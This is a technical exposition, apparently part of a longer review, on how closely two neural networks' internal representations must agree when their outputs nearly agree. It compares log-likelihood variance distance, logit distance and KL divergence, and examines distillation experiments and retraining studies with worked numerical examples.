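- **The embedding term.** The discrepancy e_y(x) is the difference of two parts, one that involves only log p(y | x) and log p′(y | x), and one that involves only the pivot's log-probabilities. Both parts use the same divisors, s(y) and s′(y). The term is the largest standard deviation, over contexts, of any such part for any token.
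- **The unembedding term.** This is the same calculation with contexts and tokens exchanged. It uses a pivot context x₀ in place of the pivot token, and standard deviations over tokens, counting every token equally.
- **The two spread terms.** One is the largest difference between s(y) and s′(y) for any token, and the other is its counterpart for contexts. Both are multiplied by a small constant λ, which Nielsen and colleagues set to 0.00001 in their experiments.

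The distance includes the spread terms because rescaling removes some real differences. If ρ is raised from 3 to 6 in the first four-token model, every logit and every standard deviation doubles, so the embedding and unembedding terms between the two versions are both zero. But their outputs differ, since the most probable token has a probability of 0.907 at ρ = 3 and 0.995 at ρ = 6. With the spread terms included, the distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is also symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so it is a metric, unlike KL divergence.

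The theorem bounds a dissimilarity called d_SVD, which compares the two models' vectors of m log-ratios after rescaling each entry to have variance 1. It uses m pairs of directions, one direction in each model, along which the two vectors have the greatest covariance, with each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. d_SVD is 1 minus the average covariance of the pairs. It lies between 0 and 1, and 0 means that the embeddings are linearly related, up to a shift. Linearly equivalent models have the same log-ratios, so d_SVD doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

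If the log-likelihood variance distance is at most ε, then d_SVD is at most 2mε, where m is the dimension of the representations. This applies to the embeddings, and to the unembeddings through the corresponding vectors. Since d_SVD never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2m). This threshold is 0.25 for two-dimensional representations and 0.0005 for 1,000-dimensional ones.

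Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and conjecture that a tighter one exists, possibly non-linear. A short calculation gives one. After rescaling, both models' log-ratios for token y have variance 1. If their correlation over contexts is r, the variance of e_y(x) is 2 − 2r. Since e_y(x) is the difference of two parts whose standard deviations are each at most ε, its variance is at most 4ε², and r is at least 1 − 2ε². The best pairing of directions gives an average covariance at least as high as pairing each log-ratio with its own counterpart, so d_SVD is at most 2ε². This bound doesn't depend on m, and it is informative for any ε below about 0.7. At ε = 0.1 and m = 2, it limits d_SVD to 0.02, where the linear bound allows 0.4. The requirement that ε be below 1/(2m) therefore comes from the published proof, not from the distance itself.

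In the four-token example, take token 1 as the pivot and leave out token 4. The log-ratio of token 2 to token 1 has a standard deviation of ρ in the first model and √2·ρ in the second. Over the four contexts, the first model's logits for token 2 are 0, ρ, 0 and −ρ, and the second model's are −ρ, ρ, 0 and 0. The normaliser is the same in every context, so it doesn't affect the variance. Dividing each model's logits by the standard deviation of its log-ratio, then subtracting the second model's results from the first's, gives 0.71, 0.29, 0 and −1, whose standard deviation is about 0.63. Because ρ cancels, this term stays at 0.63 however small the KL divergence becomes. Token 3 gives the same value, and so does the unembedding term for contexts 1 to 3. At λ = 0.00001 the spread terms are negligible, so the distance is 0.63.

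The linear bound is then 2.5, which says nothing, while the quadratic one is 0.79 and the true d_SVD is 0.25. (Strictly, the published theorem doesn't cover this pair. It requires the covariance matrix between the two models' log-ratios to be invertible, and here it isn't, because one canonical correlation is exactly zero. The quadratic argument doesn't need this condition.)

The simulated pairs of models from the 2025 paper behaved the same way. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the log-likelihood variance distance stayed between 1.316 and 1.318, and the largest d_SVD over the choices of tokens and contexts stayed above 0.999.

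The theorem also requires the set to contain all but one of the vocabulary's tokens. Every choice of m tokens from the set must give an invertible matrix L, and no token's log-ratio to the pivot may be constant over contexts, because s(y) would then be zero. Two tokens with the same unembedding break the invertibility requirement. Since the distance is a maximum, a single odd token among 50,000 can determine its value. Nielsen and colleagues conjecture that a suitably diverse subset of tokens would be enough for a valid distance. The calculation above supports this as far as the bound is concerned, because it uses only the terms for the pivot and the m tokens that define L.

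### The logit distance

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler distance. For each context, subtract one model's centred logits from the other's, square the k differences and add them up. The logit distance d is the square root of the average of this sum over contexts:

d² = average over x of Σ_y (u_y(x) − u′_y(x))²,

where u_y(x) is the first model's centred logit for token y and u′_y(x) is the second's. The embeddings aren't needed to compute it. A centred logit is log p(y | x) minus the average of the log-probabilities of all k tokens in that context, so the output probabilities are enough.

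Within one context, the distance between the centred logits is one that statisticians already use for compositional data, meaning proportions that add up to 1. It is called the Aitchison distance, and its square is

(1/2k) Σ_i Σ_j (log[p(j | x) / p(i | x)] − log[p′(j | x) / p′(i | x)])².

To see that the two agree, let a_j be the difference between the models' centred logits for token j. The difference between their log-ratios for tokens i and j is a_j − a_i, because the normalisers cancel. Squaring this and summing over all pairs (i, j) gives 2k Σ a_j² − 2(Σ a_j)². Since the logits are centred, Σ a_j is zero, so dividing by 2k leaves Σ a_j², the squared difference between the logits.

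This form shows that every pair of tokens has the same weight, however improbable the tokens are. Suppose we lower one token's logit by 6.9 in some context, in a model with 50,000 tokens. This makes the token 1,000 times less probable relative to every other. The squared logit distance in that context is 47.7, whichever token we choose, but the KL divergence is 2.8 nats if the token's original probability was one half and 0.000006 nats if it was one in a million.

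The logit distance d is also a metric, though it can be infinite if probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero in some contexts. It is a stricter test than KL divergence, which is never more than d²/2. A bound in the other direction requires a floor on the probabilities. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ in every context, with 0 < τ < 1/3, then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For a floor of one in a million, that factor is about 760 million.

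### What it implies for canonical correlation

The mean canonical correlation between the two models' embeddings is at least

1 − d² / (mμ),

and the same bound holds for their unembeddings. Here μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits over contexts. This k × k matrix has at most m eigenvalues above zero, because the logits come from m-dimensional embeddings. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the logits along one of m perpendicular directions, and μ is the smallest of them. A small μ means that there is a direction of the representation that hardly affects how predictions differ from one context to another. A change of coordinates doesn't alter μ, since it doesn't alter the logits.

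The proof splits the logit error into two parts. Let B f′(x) be the best linear prediction of the first model's embedding from the second's, and let R(x) be the residual. With G and G′ as the matrices of all k unembeddings in each model, the difference in logits is

Gᵀ R(x) + (Gᵀ B − G′ᵀ) f′(x).

The residual of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with the predictor, so the mean squares of the two parts add up to d². The part due to the residual therefore can't exceed d². For a canonical correlation c, the other model's embeddings leave a share 1 − c² of the variance unexplained, and in every direction that unexplained variance changes the logits by an amount that depends on how much they vary there. If the canonical correlations c₁ to c_m and the eigenvalues μ₁ to μ_m are both in decreasing order, this gives

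(1 − c₁²)μ₁ + (1 − c₂²)μ₂ + … + (1 − c_m²)μ_m ≤ d².

The simpler bound follows by replacing every eigenvalue with the smallest, and by using the fact that c is at least c² for numbers between 0 and 1. (The weighted inequality for embeddings uses averages of products in place of covariances. Centring the embeddings first gives the version for ordinary canonical correlations.)

The weighted inequality can give a useful bound even when the simpler one does not. Suppose m = 10, nine of the eigenvalues are 100, the last is 0.1, and d² = 2. The simple bound is 1 − 2/(10 × 0.1) = −1, which is useless. The weighted inequality leaves only one direction unconstrained. It implies that the shares 1 − c² for the nine largest correlations add up to at most 0.02, so the mean of all ten correlations is at least 0.898. This case is probably closer to real models than one with equal eigenvalues, since most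 of the variation in learned representations tends to lie in relatively few directions.

Two high correlations aren't enough for linear equivalence, because the map between the embeddings also has to match the map between the unembeddings, and canonical correlations don't test this. Rotating all the embeddings one way and all the unembeddings the other way leaves both correlations at 1 but changes the outputs completely. Nielsen and colleagues show that no coordinate-independent bound can limit how far the two fitted maps are from matching, unless they match exactly. They do prove the weaker result that applying the best-fitting maps separately to the second model's embeddings and unembeddings gives a model whose logit distance from the first is at most 2d.

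### What it implies for linear equivalence

Nielsen and colleagues test both maps together with a measure called the linear identifiability dissimilarity. Each choice of a pivot and m other tokens gives a matrix A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ, as in the exact proof. When the outputs are equal, every choice gives the same A, but otherwise A generally varies with the choice. The measure is the root mean squared distance between f(x) and A f′(x) over all contexts and all choices of tokens. It is zero exactly when the models are linearly equivalent.

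The measure exists only if L is invertible for every choice of tokens, a condition Nielsen and colleagues call general position. In two dimensions it means that no three unembeddings lie on a line, and in m dimensions that no m + 1 of them lie in a flat subspace of dimension m − 1. The embeddings must also span the space. The diversity condition is weaker because it requires L to be invertible for only one choice of tokens. Random vectors are in general position with high probability, but two interchangeable tokens are enough to violate general position.

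If both models are in general position, the dissimilarity is at most

√(2m / (k − 1)) · d / σ,

where σ is the smallest singular value of any of the first model's matrices L. For each choice of tokens, f(x) − A f′(x) equals L⁻ᵀ δ(x), where δ(x) contains the m differences between the models' log-ratios. The matrix L⁻ᵀ can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1/σ. Averaging the squared length of δ(x) over all choices gives 2m/(k − 1) times the squared difference in logits, by the same sum over pairs as in the Aitchison distance. The argument also works in the other direction. Replacing σ with the largest singular value of any L gives a lower bound on the dissimilarity.

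A small σ means that some set of m + 1 unembeddings nearly lies in a common flat subspace. Their log-ratios then barely depend on one direction of the embedding, so solving for the embedding magnifies any error along that direction. σ can't exceed the distance between the two closest unembeddings, because one of the matrices L has their difference as a column. A single pair of tokens with nearly equal unembeddings therefore makes the bound very weak. Such a pair has little effect on μ, and it may have little effect on the dissimilarity itself, which averages over all choices.

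The factor in front can also be misleading, because d adds up errors over the whole vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and m = 768, the factor is about 0.17. But if a typical logit is off by a, then d is about a√k, where k is the vocabulary size. The k then cancels, and the bound is about a√(2m)/σ, or 39a/σ.

### Logit error counts relative to the spread of the logits

In each context of the four-token example, the two models' logits differ by ρ for two tokens and are equal for the other two, so d² = 2ρ². Both non-zero eigenvalues of the logit covariance are ρ², so μ = ρ². The correlation bound is therefore 1 − 2ρ²/(2ρ²) = 0, while the true mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

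The gap arises because the bound counts the whole logit error, 2ρ², as variation in the first model's embeddings that no linear map of the second's can explain. Only half of the error is such variation. The other half comes from the mismatch between the unembeddings after that map, a term the proof discards.

The other bound does better here. The four tokens are in general position and σ is about 0.87ρ, so the linear identifiability dissimilarity is between 0.71 and 1.87. Its true value is 1.22, which is larger than the embeddings' length of 1.

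| Quantity | ρ = 3 | ρ = 6 | ρ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.129 | 0.015 | 0.00007 |
| Log-likelihood variance distance | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Logit distance d | 4.2 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Smallest spread of the logits, √μ | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Lower bound on mean canonical correlation (true value 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on linear identifiability dissimilarity (true value 1.22) | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

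As ρ increases from 3 to 12, the logit distance quadruples, but the representations become no more dissimilar because the spread of the logits quadruples too. The ratio of the logit error to that spread limits dissimilarity. For two models with m = 2, a logit distance of 1.2 guarantees a mean canonical correlation of at least 0.995 if μ = 144, but gives no guarantee if μ = 0.36.

A small logit distance does not by itself guarantee similar representations. As ρ shrinks towards zero in the example, both models approach a uniform distribution over the four tokens and the logit distance tends to zero. At ρ = 0.1, all the probabilities lie between 0.22 and 0.28 and d is 0.14, but the mean canonical correlation is still 0.5. So no threshold on d guarantees similarity for every pair of models, and neither does any threshold on KL divergence. KL divergence fails when predictions become very confident,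 and the logit distance fails when they barely depend on the context. One can check for the second failure, unlike the first, by computing μ from the logits of either model.

### How the two distances compare

The log-likelihood variance distance builds this comparison with the spread into its definition, so its bound contains no number like μ or σ. But d_SVD can be small even when the mean canonical correlation is well below 1. Suppose m = 2 and both log-ratios consist mostly of a strong component that the two models share, plus a faint component that is unrelated between them. After rescaling, the strong component accounts for nearly all the covariance, so d_SVD is close to 0, although the mean canonical correlation is only about 0.5. All three guarantees are therefore weak for directions in which the outputs hardly vary. With the logit distance, this weakness appears as a small μ or σ,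 while with the log-likelihood variance distance it arises because d_SVD gives these directions little weight.

The bound on the mean canonical correlation has the weakest assumptions. It requires only that the embeddings vary in all m directions and that the unembeddings span them, so it still holds when some tokens are interchangeable. If we replace each token in the example with two interchangeable ones, d² and μ both double and the bound is unchanged. For that pair of models, the linear identifiability dissimilarity is undefined and the theorem for the log-likelihood variance distance doesn't apply.

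Neither line of work has shown that its guarantees are tight. In the 2025 experiments, d_SVD was always below 2mε, and Nielsen and colleagues report that it grew more slowly than the bound. The image classifiers they trained were too far apart for the bound to be informative. The 2026 bound on the linear identifiability dissimilarity uses the worst σ among all choices of tokens, while the dissimilarity itself is an average over those choices. The bound is therefore likely to be loose for a large vocabulary.

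The logit distance is much easier to compute. It is an average over contexts, so a random sample of contexts gives an estimate of d², and it is smooth enough for a student model to minimise directly in training. The log-likelihood variance distance needs a standard deviation for each token over the whole dataset and then takes a maximum, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. In the bounds, computing μ requires only the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, but computing σ requires a search over every set of tokens. For 100 classes and m = 50, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ sets for each pivot. Nielsen and colleagues had to sample 200 sets per pivot in that case even to estimate the linear identifiability dissimilarity.

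Computing either distance also requires the probability of nearly every token in each context, however small. A service that returns only the 20 most probable tokens doesn't provide enough information, and neither does any feasible amount of sampled text. A token with a probability of one in a billion would almost never appear in a sample, but its logit has the same weight as any other.

A drawback of giving very unlikely tokens this weight is that a model's preferences among them may be noise, as Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out. If they are, two models can be far apart in logit distance because of differences that don't reflect anything either model learned from the data. The guarantee still holds, but it may require the models to agree on things that don't matter in practice.

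### Models of different dimension

The exact theorem in its original form, the theorem for the log-likelihood variance distance, and the linear identifiability dissimilarity all require two models with the same m. But in an appendix, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove the weighted inequality for canonical correlations for a first model of dimension m and a second of dimension m′. If m′ is smaller than m, only m′ canonical correlations exist, and the missing ones count as zero. Both models still need the same vocabulary.

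Setting the missing correlations to zero gives a limit on how well a narrow model can imitate a wide one:

d² ≥ μ_{m′+1} + μ_{m′+2} + … + μ_m.

The narrow model can match the wide one's logits along at most m′ directions, and the error is smallest when these are the directions in which the logits vary most. The rest of the variance remains as error, as it does when principal component analysis compresses data to m′ dimensions. Suppose the wide model has m = 10 and the eigenvalues are 50, 20, 10 and 5, followed by six equal to 1. Then the squared logit distance between it and any four-dimensional model is at least 6. In the exact theory, only the number of non-zero eigenvalues matters, since two models with identical outputs must have the same effective complexity. Here their sizes matter too, so a narrow model can come close to a wide one if the remaining eigenvalues are small.

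KL divergence has no such limit. Suppose a 1,000-dimensional model assigns almost all probability to a single token in each context. A two-dimensional model can place all the tokens around a circle and point each context's representation toward the right one. The KL divergence between the two models can then be arbitrarily small if the wide model's probabilities are close enough to 1. Their logit distance still has a lower bound, set by the variance in the other 998 directions.

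## What distillation preserves of a teacher's representation

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger and takes more compute to run. The student's loss measures the distance between its outputs and the teacher's, and the developer chooses which distance to use. The results on KL divergence and logit distance can directly inform that choice.

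### Matching probabilities and matching logits

In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, the loss combines the cross-entropy on the true labels with the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions to the student's. Developers of language models still use this loss. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), for example, weights the cross-entropy by 1 − α and the KL divergence by α, where α is between 0 and 1.

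Distillation often also divides both models' logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. In the four-token example, raising the temperature to T has the same effect on the outputs as dividing ρ by T. At ρ = 12, the KL divergence between the two models is 0.00007 nats at T = 1 but 0.129 nats at T = 4. As T grows, T² times the KL divergence approaches d²/(2k), where d is the logit distance and k is the number of tokens, so KL distillation at a very high temperature is nearly the same as matching logits.

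Some developers reverse the KL divergence, weighting each difference in log-probability by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. This penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. It has little effect on errors among tokens that are unlikely under both models, and in the four-token example the two directions of the KL divergence are equal.

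Distillation can instead minimise the differences between the teacher's and student's centred logits. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) use two versions of this loss: the squared logit distance d², and the average sum of absolute differences (the absolute loss), which makes training more stable. They prove that if both models give every token a probability of at least τ, then d² is at most 2|log τ| times the absolute loss. When τ is one in a million, this factor is about 28, compared with 760 million for KL divergence.

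(The names can mislead. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses "logits distillation" for minimising KL divergence, because the teacher's probabilities come from its logits.)

### When a student keeps a linearly encoded concept

Nielsen and colleagues define a concept, such as whether a statement is true, as a function that assigns each context a probability distribution over two or more values. The concept is linearly encoded in an embedding f if a linear classifier on f reproduces those probabilities exactly in every context. The classifier has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each value c, and it computes the probabilities for a context x by applying the softmax to the scores w_c·f(x) + b_c.

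A softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a concept with a definite value in every context can't meet this definition exactly. But we can take the output of a probe fitted to the teacher as the concept, and then measure how closely a probe on the student can reproduce that output.

The theorem answers this in terms of the logit distance. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the teacher's k centred unembeddings, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the probe's weight vectors. If the unembeddings span the representation space, we can write W = GQ for some matrix Q, which builds each weight vector as a combination of unembeddings. The best linear probe on the student then has a KL divergence from the concept of at most

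½ ‖Q‖² d²,

where ‖Q‖ is the largest factor by which Q can lengthen a vector.

The proof uses a probe on the student with the same combinations of unembeddings, W′ = G′Q, and the same biases. Since Gᵀf(x) is the teacher's logit vector, the teacher's probe scores are Qᵀu(x) plus the biases, and the student's are Qᵀu′(x) plus the same biases. They differ by Qᵀ(u(x) − u′(x)), whose length is at most ‖Q‖ times the length of the logit difference. The KL divergence between two softmax outputs is at most half the squared length of the difference between their scores. Averaging over contexts gives the bound for this probe, and the best probe on the student does at least as well. The student's dimension can differ from the teacher's.

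The strength of the theorem's guarantee for a concept depends on Q. If the concept is whether the teacher favours the token "is" or "are", the weight vectors are the two tokens' unembeddings, ‖Q‖ is 1, and the bound is d²/2. If the concept lies along a direction in which the unembeddings are 100 times shorter, Q has to be about 100 times larger, and the bound is 10,000 times weaker.

In the four-token example, the student loses a concept. Suppose a linear probe on the teacher separates contexts 1 and 2 from contexts 3 and 4, giving the correct value a probability of 0.88 in each context. The best-fitting linear probe on the student gives both values a probability of one half in every context. This probe diverges from the concept by 0.33 nats at every ρ, even as the KL divergence between the two models goes to zero. The theorem's upper bound on this divergence is 2 nats at every ρ, because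 Q shrinks as fast as the logit distance grows.

### Three distillation experiments

Nielsen and colleagues trained students to minimise the KL divergence, the absolute logit differences or the squared logit differences, and compared these losses on three classification tasks. For each task they trained five teachers, and for each teacher and loss, five students with different random seeds. They made all measurements on test data.

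- **Synthetic task.** The inputs are points in the plane, and each of 7 classes lies along four spiral arms, so straight lines can't separate the classes. Teachers and students are the same small network with m = 2.
- **CIFAR-100.** This is a standard set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes. The teachers are ResNet-50 image networks that had already learned from a larger dataset, and the students are smaller ResNet-18 networks. Both have m = 50.
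- **SUB.** This is a set of about 38,000 generated bird images from 33 classes. The generator also changed one attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest, and there are 33 possible attributes. A shallow network with m = 10 takes its input from DINOv2, a pretrained image model. The teachers learned to predict both class and attribute from the embedding, but the students learned only from the teachers' outputs for the 33 classes.

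| Task | Student's loss | Class accuracy | KL divergence from teacher (nats) | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 0.999 | 0.046 | 77 | 0.580 |
| | Absolute | 0.999 | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| | Squared | 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
| | Absolute | 0.492 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
| | Squared | 0.493 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 |
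| SUB | KL | 0.929 | 0.645 | 373 | 0.417 |
| | Absolute | 0.922 | 0.151 | 34 | 0.993 |
| | Squared | 0.919 | 0.173 | 32 | 0.994 |

On all three tasks, the students trained on logits had embeddings more similar to their teachers' than the KL students did, with little or no difference in class accuracy. In the plotted examples from the synthetic task, the teacher places class 1 next to classes 2 and 6. A student trained on absolute differences does the same, but a KL student gives class 1 different neighbours.

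SUB is the only task that tests concepts. A linear classifier identifies the attribute correctly 92 per cent of the time from the teachers' embeddings, but only 6 per cent of the time from the KL students' embeddings, when guessing would give 3 per cent. Its accuracy is 75 per cent for students trained on absolute differences and 72 per cent for those trained on squared differences. The KL students name the bird as well as their teachers do, but almost nothing about the attribute is linearly readable from their final layer.

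### How far the experiments support the theory

On SUB and the synthetic task, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Their divergence was about a quarter of the KL students' on SUB and smaller still on the synthetic task. These two experiments therefore don't test the natural reading of the results, that two students can be equally close to a teacher in KL divergence and yet differ in how well they preserve its representation. Any method that brought a student closer to its teacher by every measure might have produced the same pattern.

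Surprisingly, the KL students did worse than the other students on KL divergence, the objective they were trained on. On these two tasks the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so an exact copy would bring every distance to zero. A likely reason is that KL training almost stops correcting a label once both models consider it very unlikely. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives a label a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion, this gradient has a magnitude of about 0.000001, while the gradient of the squared logit difference has a magnitude of about 14. The KL students may also have overfit, matching their teachers better on the training data than on the test data.

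The CIFAR-100 comparison is closer to fair. The KL students were slightly closer to the teacher in KL divergence, at 1.29 nats against 1.33 and 1.32 for the other students, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.515, against 0.767 and 0.763. This is good evidence that KL divergence doesn't determine similarity. But 1.3 nats is a large divergence, and all the students were well below the teachers' accuracy of 0.54, so the experiment provides little evidence about students that have nearly matched their teachers.

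On the synthetic task, ordinary training brought the KL students to within 0.046 nats of their teachers, but the correlation between student and teacher embeddings was 0.58. So models can have dissimilar embeddings despite a fairly small divergence even when they are trained in the ordinary way rather than constructed for the purpose.

The mean canonical correlation is a safer basis for these conclusions than the linear identifiability dissimilarity, which Nielsen and colleagues also report. They define the square of this dissimilarity first, but don't specify in the main tables or the appendix whether the reported values are squared. For the synthetic task, the values for the KL, absolute and squared losses are 49.5, 1.44 and 0.20 in the main table, but 6.07, 0.17 and 0.20 in the appendix. Taking square roots doesn't reconcile the two lists. The KL students have by far the largest values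 in both, but the order of the absolute-loss and squared-loss students changes.

The dissimilarity values may also not be comparable across students, because the dissimilarity is a distance in the first model's coordinates. On CIFAR-100 it was 4.56 for the absolute loss and 0.66 for the squared loss, although the logit distances were almost equal. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the students' unembeddings explain the gap. By their definition, the unembeddings could explain it only if the student was the first model, and then the values for different students are in different units.

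The reported uncertainties also cover less than they appear to, because their formula combines the variation among each teacher's five students but leaves out differences between teachers. The correlation for the KL students on SUB is 0.42 in the published version of the paper but was 0.79 in an earlier version, although the accuracies are the same in both. Both correlations are far below 0.99.

The concept theorem may not explain the SUB result by itself. With a logit distance of 34, the bound is about 578‖Q‖² nats. A probe that ignores the embedding and gives all 33 attributes equal probability is never more than 3.5 nats from the concept, so the theorem's bound is tighter than this only if ‖Q‖ is below about 0.08. That is possible if the teachers' logits are very spread out, but it would need checking.

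The design of SUB also favours a large effect, because the teachers' training required them to encode the attributes, while a student can name the bird without them. Probes are mostly used to look for concepts that a model learned because they helped with prediction, and a student would have its own reason to learn those. Nielsen and colleagues write on a conference poster that KL distillation "fails to preserve label rankings and linear concepts", but the experimental evidence about concepts comes from this one dataset.

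### The cost of matching unlikely labels

Nielsen and colleagues describe a trade-off in matching a teacher's preferences among very unlikely labels. Doing so preserves the structure of the teacher's representation, but these preferences may be noise, which the student may learn too.

This drawback is hard to see in the main experiments, where students trained on logits were about one percentage point less accurate than KL students on SUB and about one point more accurate on CIFAR-100. It does appear when the student's representation has few dimensions. In a further experiment on SUB, Nielsen and colleagues used a single teacher of dimension 10 and varied the student's dimension from 2 to 10. KL students matched the teacher's class accuracy with only 3 dimensions, while students trained on logits needed at least 6. As the dimension grew, attributes became much easier to read from the students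 trained on logits but hardly any easier to read from the KL students.

This fits the limit on how closely a narrow model can match a wide one's logits. A student trained with squared error uses its few dimensions for the directions in which the logits vary most, whether or not they help to separate the likely classes. With KL divergence, the student can use those dimensions for the distinctions that affect the prediction, which may be better if the only goal is a small model with accurate predictions.

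The trade-off should be sharper for language models. If 100 tokens out of 50,000 are plausible in some context, they account for only 0.2 per cent of the terms in the squared logit distance, so most of the training signal could come from tokens the student will almost never produce. An intermediate temperature would give unlikely tokens some weight without giving them equal weight. But the KL students in these experiments minimised the ordinary divergence, so the results don't show how much of the gap a higher temperature would close.

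### Evidence from language models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated this comparison on language models, using KL and logit losses and measuring linear similarity in the final layer. A few related experiments show how some forms of distillation affect language models' representations.

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) distilled Pythia-410M, an open language model with 1,024-dimensional representations, into students of five widths, using KL divergence at a temperature of 2. Even the student with the teacher's full width remained 0.586 nats per token from the teacher, and the narrowest, with 128 dimensions, was 1.32 nats away. They also fitted linear probes for six yes-or-no concepts, including whether a text is in French, contains code or concerns sports. Probe accuracy differed by only 1.3 percentage points on average between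 the teacher and the narrowest student, and for two concepts it was higher in the student.

This result is compatible with the SUB result, although the two seem opposed. Predicting a text's next word requires detecting whether the text is in French, so a student would probably learn to do this under any reasonable loss. The probes also read the twelfth of 24 layers, where the theorems don't apply, and the experiment had no students trained on logits for comparison. It suggests that KL distillation is unlikely to erase broad concepts that matter for prediction. Finer ones could still disappear, and Sarkar and Deka attribute the remaining loss to thousands of fine-grained features that the students are too narrow to represent.

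A probe can also keep working after distillation because the student already had the representation beforehand. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated, but on the main test set the probes' AUC (a score for how well they rank unsafe requests above safe ones) changed by no more than 0.011. This result doesn't measure what a student takes from its teacher's output distribution, because the distilled models were trained on 800,000 samples curated with R1, without matching its probabilities, and were compared with their base models instead of with R1.

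*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares DistilGPT-2 with its teacher, GPT-2, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score with a maximum of 1. It matches layers by their relative depth. The score falls from 0.9998 in the early layers to 0.79 in the late ones. But linear CKA is invariant only to rotations and uniform rescaling, so it can fall below 1 for two models that are linearly equivalent. The 0.79 therefore doesn't measure how far the student is from linear equivalence.

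A developer with access to the teacher's internal vectors can train the student on them as well as on the outputs. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which distils language models into versions that store numbers in a 4-bit format, adds a penalty for low CKA between teacher and student at selected layers. Its output loss is a KL divergence over only the teacher's 8,192 most probable tokens in each context, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. This saves memory but leaves the other tokens out of the output loss, so the student has to learn any structure found only in those tokens' probabilities through the CKA penalty.

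## How similar independently trained networks turn out to be

Ordinary training sometimes produces dissimilar pairs of networks like those in the counterexample theorem, but it seems to avoid many of the rearrangements the theorem allows. A low loss alone can't explain this, so the data, the architecture or the training process must be at least partly responsible.

### Ten retrainings of one image classifier

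Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained the same classifier ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, starting from different random weights each time. A ResNet-18 image network computed the embeddings and a smaller network computed the unembeddings. Both had two dimensions, so a plot shows the whole representation.

In each run, the photographs of a class formed a cluster, and the clusters lay in a ring around the centre. The trucks were between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. An invertible linear map can stretch, rotate or reflect a ring, but it can't change which clusters are next to each other, so no linear map can align these two runs. Their mean canonical correlation was 0.55, close to the 0.5 of the four-token example, even though their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18 nats.

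However, the two models' outputs were far apart, with a KL divergence of 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other. This is almost as large as their test losses, so the models were about as far from each other as from the right answers. The experiment shows that equally good models can have dissimilar representations, but it doesn't test models with nearly equal outputs. The KL students in the synthetic distillation task came much closer to their teachers' outputs and still had dissimilar embeddings, but they weren't trained independently.

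Using two dimensions also makes rearrangements unusually damaging. On a ring, each class has only two neighbours, and ten classes can form 181,440 different rings, ignoring rotations and reflections. In nine dimensions, the ten class centres could all be equally far apart. Swapping some of them would then only rotate or reflect the whole arrangement, which is a linear map, so the class centres of the two models would still be perfectly correlated. An ordinary ten-class image classifier has room for such an arrangement because its last layer has hundreds of dimensions. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens can't all be equally far apart, and some rearrangements would change the representation in ways that no linear map can undo.

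The order of the classes wasn't random. Automobiles and trucks were neighbours in all ten runs, and so were cats and dogs. In a random ring, two given classes are neighbours with probability 2/9, so the chance of a given pair being neighbours in all ten runs is about 3 in 10 million. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in five runs, and in four others frogs were between them.

Nielsen and colleagues suggest that moving similar-looking classes apart would make the predictions worse, but that other classes have several equally good positions. This fits the four-token example, where the swap barely changes the predictions only if they are confident. A classifier that often can't distinguish cats from dogs has to give both a substantial probability, and in two dimensions it can do this only if the two classes are neighbours.

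### Wider networks

In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers but kept the embeddings two-dimensional. The inputs were 20,000 points drawn from a normal distribution in the plane. Each class was a slice of the circle together with the opposite slice, and there were 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. For each combination of width and number of classes, they trained 20 networks and kept the ones with an accuracy above 90 per cent:

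| Classes | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | under 5 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | under 5 | under 5 | 10 | 12 | 19 |

Wider networks had a smaller average log-likelihood variance distance between them, and this distance varied less from pair to pair. Their representations were also more similar, as measured by d_SVD. Roeder and colleagues had reported the same tendency as models and datasets grew.

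Accuracy may explain part of this trend. Networks that barely pass 90 per cent accuracy make more mistakes, and different networks probably make different ones. The experiment doesn't compare wide and narrow networks with the same loss. But accuracy can't explain the whole trend. Every point in this task has exactly one correct class, so even a loss near zero wouldn't guarantee similarity.

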